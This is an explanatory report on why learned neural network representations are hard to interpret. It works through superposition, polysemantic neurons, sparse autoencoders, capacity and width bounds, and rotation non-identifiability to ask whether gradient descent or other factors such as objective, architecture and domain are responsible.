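# Why learned neural representations are hard to interpret, and whether the training method is to blame

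## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by numerical connections. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines its behaviour by adjusting the connections, example after example, until the outputs are right. The engineers who train it can inspect every number in the finished network and still not know what most of its parts do.

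A small language model shows the difficulty. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a one-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) with 512 neurons and looked at what made each neuron fire. One fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. It is therefore hard to tell what the model is reading from this neuron alone. Image networks have such neurons too, including one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

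One explanation for why neural networks are hard to interpret is that gradient-based training reaches right answers through messy internal computations that some other procedure would avoid. A rival explanation is that any system that spreads what it learns over shared units will be hard to read, however it was trained. If the training method is at fault, a different method might produce networks that are just as capable and much easier to understand.

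### What "hard to interpret" means

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word "interpretability" for several different things, often without defining it. This report calls a network hard to interpret if it takes a great deal of work to give a correct account of what its internal parts compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical test of correctness. Someone understands a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something else useful, such as control it.

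People use "interpreting a network" to mean at least three jobs. Reading a single unit means saying what makes it fire and what its firing does. Finding the features means working out which properties of the input the network represents, anywhere in the network. Explaining the whole computation means following those properties from input to output, and this can remain unsolved even after the other two jobs are done. Even on a simple task, the computation can be hard to recognize. One small transformer learned to do clock arithmetic with a method built on Fourier transforms (sums of waves), where a person would simply carry, and Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Finding a feature also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore grade claims about features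 on a six-level scale, from "this property is present in the activations" up to an explanation of the computation.

### Weights, activations and gradient descent

Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function called the activation function. A common one turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The unit's output is called its activation. The weights are fixed once training ends, but activations change with every input. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activations the network produces, together with the weights that produce that pattern.

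Training needs an objective, a quantity to improve, such as the average error on the training examples. It also needs a learning rule, a procedure for changing the weights. Gradient descent is the usual rule. It asks of every weight how the error would change if that weight went up a little, then moves the weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. Take a unit that multiplies its input by a single weight w = 1. The input is 2 and the output should be 6, so the output of 2 gives a squared error of 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16. With η = 0.1 the weight rises to 2.6, the output to 5.2, and the squared error falls to 0.64. A real network has many layers and up to billions of weights or more, and backpropagation is the method that makes the slopes affordable: it starts from the error at the output and works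 back through the layers, which yields the slope for every weight in one pass. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step.

Networks can also be trained with learning rules other than gradient descent. A Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between units that are active together. Evolutionary search makes random changes and keeps the ones that score better. Either could, in principle, be used for the same objective as gradient descent, so the rule and the objective need separate names.

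### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Suppose a network has to record which of 100 animals is in a picture. A local code gives each animal its own unit, so it needs 100 units, and one active unit identifies the animal. A sparse code might use 15 units and switch on two for each animal. This gives 105 possible pairs, which is enough, and any one active unit narrows the choice to about 13 animals. A dense distributed code needs only seven units, since seven on-off units have 128 patterns, but each unit is then on for about half of the animals and means almost nothing alone. Both the sparse and dense codes are called "distributed" because each concept involves several or many units and each unit takes part in many concepts.

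*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) makes the classic argument for sharing, which is that it is efficient. Its best illustration is coarse coding. Overlapping circular zones cover a surface, and each zone has a unit that switches on when a dot falls inside it. Larger zones make each unit less precise, but a moving dot then crosses more boundaries, so the set of active units changes more often and locates the dot more precisely. In a space of k dimensions, the accuracy grows as n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones, so doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies the accuracy by 32. The scheme fails when too many dots are present at once.

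Hinton and colleagues accepted that in a distributed representation "each active unit is less specific in its meaning", so a single unit no longer stands for one thing. They also doubted that local codes in hand-wired networks were as clear as they seemed. The designer's feeling of understanding could be "illusory" if the network's behavior actually came from the pattern of interacting units.

They did not expect the units to be arbitrary, though. They argued that finding good patterns amounts to finding the regularities of the domain. In one example, the possible strings consist of w or l, then i or e, then g or r, and only "wig" and "leg" are words. Units for single letters cannot distinguish words from non-words, but units for the pairs "wi" and "le", together with a unit for the last letter, can. A pair unit does not specify the whole string, but it captures a real regularity of this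 small language.

An experiment in the chapter also bears on whether the training method is to blame. A simulated network learned to map 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. The layer had enough units to give each word its own, but the network learned a distributed code, with each unit involved in many words. When the experimenters removed a middle unit, errors typically rose slightly for several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of another word. The network was a Boltzmann machine, trained without backpropagation. Its units switch on and off at random, and its weights change according to how often the two units they join are active together. The result shows that backpropagation is not solely responsible for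 distributed codes. It does not rule out gradient descent in the broad sense as the cause, because the Boltzmann machine's learning rule also follows a gradient.

### Features, superposition and fracture

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, for instance "this text is in Arabic script". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to write. Their working definition is a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They model a feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. The standard example comes from networks that turn words into lists of numbers, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a result close to "queen".

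A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Whether we should expect features to align with neurons at all depends on the architecture, which is how the units are laid out and connected. In some layers, one can rotate the axes and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's outputs, so no single axis is special. An activation function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom to rotate the axes. The neurons then form a privileged basis, a set of axes that features have some reason to align with, although they often don't.

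Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. It works when few features are active at once, because the overlaps then rarely cause errors.

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but finding one does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues stress that rotating the features away from the neuron axes is enough to make neurons polysemantic. If a layer of two neurons represents two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap.

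A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding features that do not match neurons. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activity, so most fᵢ end up at zero. In their main analysis, Bricken and colleagues turned the 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One of these fires for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron that tracks this feature most closely responds to a mix of non-English languages. Not everyone thinks the second network is necessary. In *Language Model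 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons of language models provide as sparse a set of features as an SAE does.

Superposition concerns limited room, but a network can also be badly organised when it has room to spare. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call this a fractured entangled representation (FER), in which a single concept is split into redundant pieces and unrelated concepts interfere with each other. For example, a network might do arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics, or an image generator might be unable to change a person's hair colour without changing the foliage behind them. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent regularities apart. One way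 to check is a weight sweep, in which the experimenter changes a single weight over a range of values and watches the output. If hair and foliage change together, the two are entangled.

### Five candidate causes

*Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness, lists four design choices that researchers vary when they use deep networks as models of the brain: objective, architecture, learning rule and training data. Any of these could make a network hard to interpret. So could the economy of its code, which designers don't set directly because it depends on how many features must share the available units.

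The case against the learning rule is that gradient descent adjusts every weight in whatever direction lowers the error at that moment, and nothing in the rule rewards keeping a concept in one place.

Kumar and colleagues, often cited for that argument, make a more careful claim. They criticize "conventional SGD", meaning SGD on a fixed architecture with a single target objective. They also expect fracture from evolutionary algorithms that optimize a single fixed objective, and they think SGD used to search for novelty might produce much less of it. On their account, fracture depends mainly on the objective and the path the network takes to reach it.

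The training objective can make a neuron polysemantic without any contribution from the learning rule. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small calculation. A model has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own right answer. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right but must guess among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for language models, and any learning rule that minimises it well enough here will make the neuron polysemantic. A squared-error loss need not favour a polysemantic neuron.

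There is some direct evidence that architecture affects how easy neurons are to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that 99 to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements. Both versions had the same size and training data, and both were trained with gradient descent.

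On the economy explanation, features must share units when a network has more features than units. This explains superposition well but fracture poorly, because storing arithmetic twice would take up more of the space that the network is short of.

The remaining possible source of difficulty is the domain. Language contains an enormous number of facts and exceptions, so a correct account of any system that has learned them will be long. Some of what a network learns may also be unfamiliar to the people studying it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a protein-folding model that learns a chemical structure no human yet understands. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a short forum post, treats the domain as the main source of difficulty.

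These accounts part ways when an experimenter swaps the learning rule and leaves everything else alone.

| Main cause | Effect of changing only the learning rule | Change that should matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Clear change in how readable the network is | None |
| Objective and path | Little, if the new rule takes a similar route to the same target | A different target, or a different order of learning |
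| Architecture | Little | Other activation functions or connections |
| Economy of the code | Little, if the network still has to store as many features | More units for the same features |
| Complexity of the domain | Little | A simpler task |

A null result would be evidence against the learning rule as the cause, but it would not show which of the other four causes is responsible. A positive result is harder to interpret, because changing the rule usually also changes the path the network takes during training, and may require a different architecture (backpropagation, unlike evolution, requires activation functions that have slopes). The causes can also act together, in which case a better rule would remove only part of the difficulty.

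### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of two learning rules should use networks of the same size that do the same task equally well. A network that performs worse may be easier to read because it has learned less. Size matters because extra units reduce the need for features to share units, and because any type of model is hard to read when it is large enough. Lipton noted that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs, though supposedly transparent, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Complaints about "giant inscrutable matrices" may therefore be partly about size.

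Comparisons must also use the same measure of interpretability, and this is probably the easiest condition to break. In the 2023 model with 512 neurons, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer language model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Both models were trained by gradient descent, but the models, the tools and the standards of success all differ. Cammarata also concedes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing".

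Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can also depend on whether one examines its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by these inputs, but its only effect on the output is to add the word "John".

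High scores also need a control, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. In a stricter test, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) gave a judge model a written description of a neuron and asked it whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The test doesn't depend on how the network learned, so experimenters could run it on networks trained with two different learning rules, provided they put the same effort into writing the descriptions for both.

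## Why an efficient code mixes concepts

If the most accurate code that fits into a network makes each unit respond to several concepts, then any training method that finds that code will produce units that are hard to interpret, whether it uses gradient descent, evolution or random search. This argument mainly requires that the layer have fewer units than there are features to represent, and that most features be inactive most of the time.

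### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two independent features, x₁ and x₂, are each active with probability p. An active feature has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an inactive one is zero. A network with a single hidden unit should reproduce both values at its two outputs.

One option is to keep x₁ and drop x₂. The first output is then perfect and the second is always zero, so the expected squared error is the average of x₂², which is p/3. The other option is to let the features share the unit with opposite signs:

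h = x₁ − x₂

The network estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. If only x₁ is active, with value 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. The outputs are also correct if only x₂ is active, because h is then negative. Errors occur only when both features are active. With x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each output is too low by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p². Since the error occurs in both outputs, the expected squared error is 2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3.

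At p = 0.05, the error is about 0.0008 for sharing and 0.0167 for dropping a feature, so sharing's error is 20 times smaller. The network that drops x₂ could do slightly better by outputting the average value of x₂ instead of zero. Its error would then be p/3 − p²/4, the lowest possible for any code that ignores x₂, but sharing's error would still be 19 times smaller. So whenever p is below 4/7, the best use of the single unit is to have it respond to both features.

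The exact threshold depends on the features. Shi and colleagues work through a case where each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability p. When two features that share a unit are both on, they cancel exactly, and the unit looks as though both were off. Sharing therefore gives an expected error of 2p², while dropping one feature gives p, so sharing has the lower error only when p is below 1/2.

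The example also depends on the ReLU. A linear readout of h leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are, so the total error for the two features is exactly the same as if one had been dropped. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a linear formula fitted to the activations. Here a linear probe would get a mediocre score for a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

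### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues built a larger version of this trade-off and trained it. Their toy model squeezes n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. The vector b holds a bias for each output. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i adds to the loss.

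When a model is trained to represent five features in two dimensions, the number it represents depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, the model represents only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

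A formula for the version without the ReLU helps to explain this:

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features. The second sum is interference, which grows when the features' directions overlap. In a linear model, the interference always cancels the benefit of an extra feature, so the model never represents more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU removes part of the interference. When one feature is active, a negative overlap makes another feature's output negative before the ReLU, which sets it to zero. A small negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the true signals. The remaining interference comes mostly from inputs with several active features, and those inputs become rare as sparsity rises.

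The change from dropping a feature to sharing a dimension is abrupt because the loss curves of the two solutions cross. In the worked example, if the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance r, sharing gives a loss of (1 + r)p²/6 and dropping the second feature gives a loss of rp/3. Sharing therefore has the lower loss when p is below 2r/(1 + r). A feature a tenth as important as its partner should share the unit if p is below 0.18, and the network should otherwise ignore it. Elhage and colleagues compared closed-form losses of this kind with trained models and found a sharp boundary in both, which they call a phase change.

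But their calculation compares only three hand-picked solutions. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath found another regime through an exact calculation for a model without a bias. When two features are both common and important, the best weights can point the same way, so the unit responds to both features and its output doesn't distinguish them.

In a bigger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the trained directions formed regular shapes. One can measure the share of a dimension that feature i receives as

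Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it gets, is 1 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1/2 if it belongs to an opposite pair. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the values clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). The triangle shows why such shapes work. Its directions are 120 degrees apart, so one active feature of strength 1 sends −1/2 to each of the other two outputs, and the ReLU sets both to zero. If all three features are equally active, they cancel and the information is lost. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model, and Shi and colleagues report that other objectives and correlated data give other arrangements.

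Correlations also affect which features share a dimension. In small trained models, features that never occurred together tended to be represented in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together got separate dimensions if there was room. Sharing only causes errors when both features are active, so an efficient code favours the combinations that a human reader would find most arbitrary. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests are good candidates for sharing a neuron because they rarely appear together.

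The toy model's hidden layer has no activation function and hence no privileged basis, so the results so far don't concern single neurons. So that they could study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained a model with five hidden neurons on ten features. When the features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active about 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons each represented one feature and the other two shared three features. When they were active 8% of the time or less, all five neurons were polysemantic.

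The same happened when the hidden layer had to compute something, in this case the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Without sharing, each feature takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could serve only 20 features. The neurons stayed monosemantic (one feature each) when features were active 30% of the time, but all of them were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for some others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that most excite such a neuron would think it represented a single feature.

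### How many features fit

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a consequence of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The Welch bound gives the price. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

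or more. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the numbers of the dictionary and the language model described earlier, this comes to 0.041. However many more features one adds, the bound never rises above 0.044.

The squared overlaps between one feature and all the others sum to at least (d − m)/m on average, which is 7 in this example. One active feature of strength 1 therefore causes interference with a total squared size of 7. In the best arrangement, this interference is spread across thousands of other features, at about 0.04 each. If only one feature were active, a threshold slightly above 0.04 would remove nearly all of the interference, while a linear readout would keep all of it.

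When k of a layer's d possible features are active together, their contributions to the activations overlap, and the width the layer needs depends on how the features are read out. According to the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect, a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a width that grows roughly as k², while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs only about k·log(d/k). In both cases k matters far more than d, because the width grows only logarithmically with d. Sharing neurons among features therefore helps most in domains with very many rare features, as language seems to have.

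*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as one of allocation. It defines a feature's capacity, Cᵢ, as the share of a dimension the feature gets, and proves that the capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions. To minimise the loss, a network should give each feature more capacity until the benefit of a little more falls to a threshold λ, which is the same for all features. A feature whose benefit is still above λ at Cᵢ = 1 gets a whole dimension, one whose benefit never reaches λ gets nothing, and those in between share dimensions. This rule does not depend on how the network finds its weights, because it assumes only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that some set of weights can realise each allocation.

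Whether there is anything in between depends on the statistics of the features. Scherlis and colleagues solved a model with squared activations, in which the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and k now stands for kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. High kurtosis means the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. As k grows, the first term, which rewards representing features correctly, outweighs the interference term. If k is 3 (the value for a bell curve) or less, the best allocation represents each feature fully or not at all. If k is above 3, features share when their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ.

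Suppose a feature is nonzero a fraction p of the time, when it is either +a or −a. Its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing can help only if p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05 the kurtosis is 20, and features share if their importance is between about a tenth of the threshold and the threshold itself. How features share also depends on the architecture. This model's best solutions put features into one large interfering group, whereas the ReLU model forms small separate shapes.

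### Computing with shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks can also share neurons among features when computing new features from the ones they hold. The paper's test task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of m on-off inputs, only a few of which are active at once. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which requires 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs.

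Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron switches on when at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging all the neurons that receive two particular features indicates whether both are present. Each of those neurons also responds to many other pairs, but these differ from neuron to neuron, so their effect on the average is small when inputs are sparse. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes this as sparsity allowing a network to reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations.

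The number of neurons then needs to grow only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a width of about √m suffices for one layer, leaving out logarithmic factors. For deep networks, which need extra layers to clean up accumulated errors, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of about m^(2/3) suffices. These results describe networks with very large m. The proof for unshared inputs uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸, and with natural logarithms that factor alone is about five million for 1,000 inputs. If every constant is set to 1, the construction starts to save neurons only at around 10,000 inputs. It shows that dense sharing can work in principle, but gives little indication of the sizes at which sharing becomes worthwhile.

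In the same paper, Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights already contains the AND of every pair of input features in a form that a linear readout can extract. For a given pair, the readout adds the outputs of the neurons in which the two inputs have weights of the same sign and subtracts the others. The total is near 1 if both features are active and near 0 otherwise. So concepts can be mixed across neurons without any learning rule. This also means that a researcher using a probe could find such an AND in a network that never uses it.

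Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* to derive a limit on how far computation can be shared. If the weights alone determine which of many possible tasks a network performs, they must contain enough information to tell the tasks apart. For example, 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, so specifying a task as an ordered list of 1,000 pairs takes about 18,900 bits. A network with a single square matrix of 8-bit weights would need at least 49 neurons to hold that much information.

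In general, computing m′ features of this kind takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit also give an explicit, error-free construction that comes close to the bound.

| Requirement for m′ features | Neurons, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Give each its own neuron | m′ |
| Compute them from shared inputs | at least √(m′ log m′), and √m′ · log m′ is enough |
| Only hold them in shared directions | log m′ can be enough |

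Hänni and colleagues' first construction uses fewer neurons than the minimum in the middle row. Adler and Shavit explain that it solves an easier problem, because only the neurons are shared and each input and output has its own place.

The lower bound holds for any architecture and activation function, and even for models that are not neural networks, provided that parameters determine the task. No training method can get around it. It also limits mixing, since n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whereas they could passively hold exponentially many. The bound doesn't establish whether trained networks use anything like these constructions, but Adler and Shavit report some evidence that they do. A technique in their construction, which routes inputs into overlapping "channels" for particular outputs, later turned up in small networks trained by ordinary gradient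 descent.

### Width, loss and training speed

If language models share dimensions in this way, wider models should have less interference and therefore lower loss. Liu, Liu and Gore argued in 2025 that when a model represents all its features in superposition, its loss should be inversely proportional to its width. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (2026), Guo, Liu and Gore studied when a model does this. They trained the toy model at different widths on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time.

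Narrow models represented some features well and left out the rest, even though all the features were statistically identical. Even these models represented more features than they had dimensions. As the width m increased, the left-out group shrank, and it disappeared at a critical width. This critical width grows as E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features and n is the total number of features. For the values used here, that is about 265, times a constant of order one. Below the critical width, the loss hardly depended on width. Above it, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, because interference from the active features acts as random noise with a variance of about E/m.

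The link to real language models is less certain. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, note that the inverse-width law of Liu, Liu and Gore assumes fairly balanced feature frequencies, whereas in language some features are far more common than others. Shi and colleagues accept that the measured losses of language models fit the law, but regard the mechanism as unproven. A wider model must also be shallower at a fixed size, because a transformer's parameter count grows roughly as its depth times the square of its width. In the 152 model shapes that Sun and colleagues trained, the best depth rose as about the 0.46 power of the parameter count, so the corresponding width rose as only about the 0.27 power.

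Overlap may also speed up learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a "student" network to copy a fixed "teacher" that rescales each of 1,024 features, some much more common than others. When the student had a dimension for every feature, gradient descent learned the common features first and the rare ones late. In one setting the loss fell as the 0.09 power of time, so halving it would take about 2,000 times as many steps. When the features had to share 512 dimensions or fewer, the exponent in mid-training was close to 1 in every setting, so halving the loss would take only about twice as many steps. Chen and colleagues think this happens because every weight in the student receives signals from common and rare features together, so all the features improve at once. Later in training, the narrow student's loss reaches a floor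 that the wide student's doesn't.

If this carried over to ordinary networks, it would be a reason, besides final accuracy, for gradient descent to favour mixed codes. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the overlapping directions were random and fixed in advance, so training didn't determine whether features shared directions. The comparison was also uneven. Only the narrow student had a ReLU and a bias, and Chen and colleagues say that the exponent of 1 appears only with those two components.

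### From the best code to a trained network

The capacity argument also applies to alternatives to gradient descent. In the setting of Guo and colleagues, a network of width 1,000 that gave each represented feature its own dimension would have to ignore 9,000 of the 10,000 features. Its average squared error per feature would be about 0.006, whereas their large-scale formula gives about 0.0009 for a network whose features share dimensions. Any network of that width with an error well below 0.006 must therefore be mixing features, however it was trained. So a learning rule that appears to give each feature its own neuron needs to be compared with gradient descent on the same task, at equal width and accuracy.

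Which code is best can depend on the objective and on how resource use is measured. Elhage and colleagues could easily remove superposition from their toy models by adding a penalty on total hidden activity, but this raised the loss. Training against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) also reduced superposition, though the alterations had to reach 80% of the input's size to eliminate it fully. Neither change altered the learning rule. They also point out that the true constraint on large models is computation, not the number of neurons. If only active neurons required computation, splitting a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones would require no more of it, and concepts would have little reason to share neurons. Mixture-of-experts models partly meet this condition, because they run only a fraction of their neurons on each input.

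It is also uncertain whether a given learning rule reaches the best code. The theorems don't cover this, and the toy-model results all come from networks trained by gradient descent, which often failed to find the best solution. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another. For the models with ten features and five neurons, they trained 1,000 copies at each sparsity level and showed the one with the lowest loss. That is a sensible way to study the optimum, but it makes the published pictures tidier than the results of a typical training run. An evolutionary or Hebbian rule might get stuck in different places, and these results don't show whether its networks would be easier to read.

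A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove that a network had too few neurons to give each feature its own, as the earlier example of two rotated features showed. The mixed selectivity of neurons in the cortex, which respond to combinations of variables, may have other causes as well. Even the premise that features are sparse is partly an assumption. Elhage and colleagues support it with the good example of a language model, which may know about people who come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. But Hänni and colleagues, whose theorems depend on sparsity, considered it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

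## Why fitting the data does not fix what each unit means

The capacity argument applies to layers with fewer units than features. A network with enough units to give each feature its own can still mix features, because many different internal codes produce the same outputs. Training that compares networks only by how well they fit the data does not favor the code a person could read. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when even unlimited data cannot determine its internal quantities.

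### Two causes and a rotation

Imagine a program that draws discs. Two independent numbers control each picture: s₁ sets the disc's size and s₂ its brightness. The program draws both from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

u₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

A high u₁ means the disc is big and bright, and a high u₂ means it is bright but small. Each new number has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, so they are also independent standard Gaussians. This works because the joint density of s₁ and s₂ is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation does not change that distance.

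A second program could therefore draw u₁ and u₂ at random, convert them back to size and brightness, and produce pictures with the same distribution as the first program's. A network that encodes the pictures as u₁ and u₂ fits them as well as one that encodes size and brightness, but each of its units responds equally to size and brightness. Encodings rotated by any other angle fit equally well.

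### Rotating a hidden layer

The weights of a network have the same freedom. If there is no activation function between two layers, the network computes W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix R

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

Suppose a network has two hidden units that hold the values a and b, and its output is 2a + 3b. A second network could have units that hold a + b and a − b, with output weights of 2.5 and −0.5. With a = 1 and b = 2, the first network computes 2 + 6 = 8 and the second computes 7.5 + 0.5 = 8. The two networks give the same output for every input, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart.

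For a layer of 512 units, R has 262,144 entries that can vary in this way. Many training runs add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This restricts R but still allows every rotation, because rotating the weights doesn't change that sum, so 130,816 independent angles can still vary.

A ReLU between the layers removes most of this freedom. Suppose two hidden units receive 1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, as with the discs, they become 0 and −1.41, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 0. Inputs of 0 and 0 would give the same result in the rotated layer, so no later weights can recover the difference between the two pairs of inputs.

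Two kinds of change still preserve a ReLU network's output for every input. One is reordering the units. The other is multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, which works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). This equation can fail when c is negative. For example, with z = 2 and c = −1, the left side is 0 and the right side is −2. Neither change affects which inputs make a unit fire, which is why the neurons form a privileged basis.

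Real data can restore some freedom in what each unit represents. If two units receive only positive inputs, the ReLU leaves them unchanged, so one can mix them as long as the mixtures stay positive. A privileged basis also rules out only rotations of a finished solution, so a quite different set of neurons may fit the training data just as well, and nothing guarantees that either set is readable. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random directions, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.

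Some parts of a network have no privileged basis. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. No activation function acts directly on this list, so the network's outputs do not determine what any particular number in it, such as the 17th, means.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

The disc example depends on the causes being Gaussian, at least when the data are a linear mixture of them. Two independent causes, each spread evenly over the same range, fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond, in which one coordinate must be near zero whenever the other is extreme. The new coordinates are therefore dependent, and linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to recover non-Gaussian causes, though not their order or scale.

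The problem returns when the causes are mixed nonlinearly. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any set of two or more independent causes with a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one functions can remix the causes so that every new variable depends on every cause, while the joint distribution stays the same.

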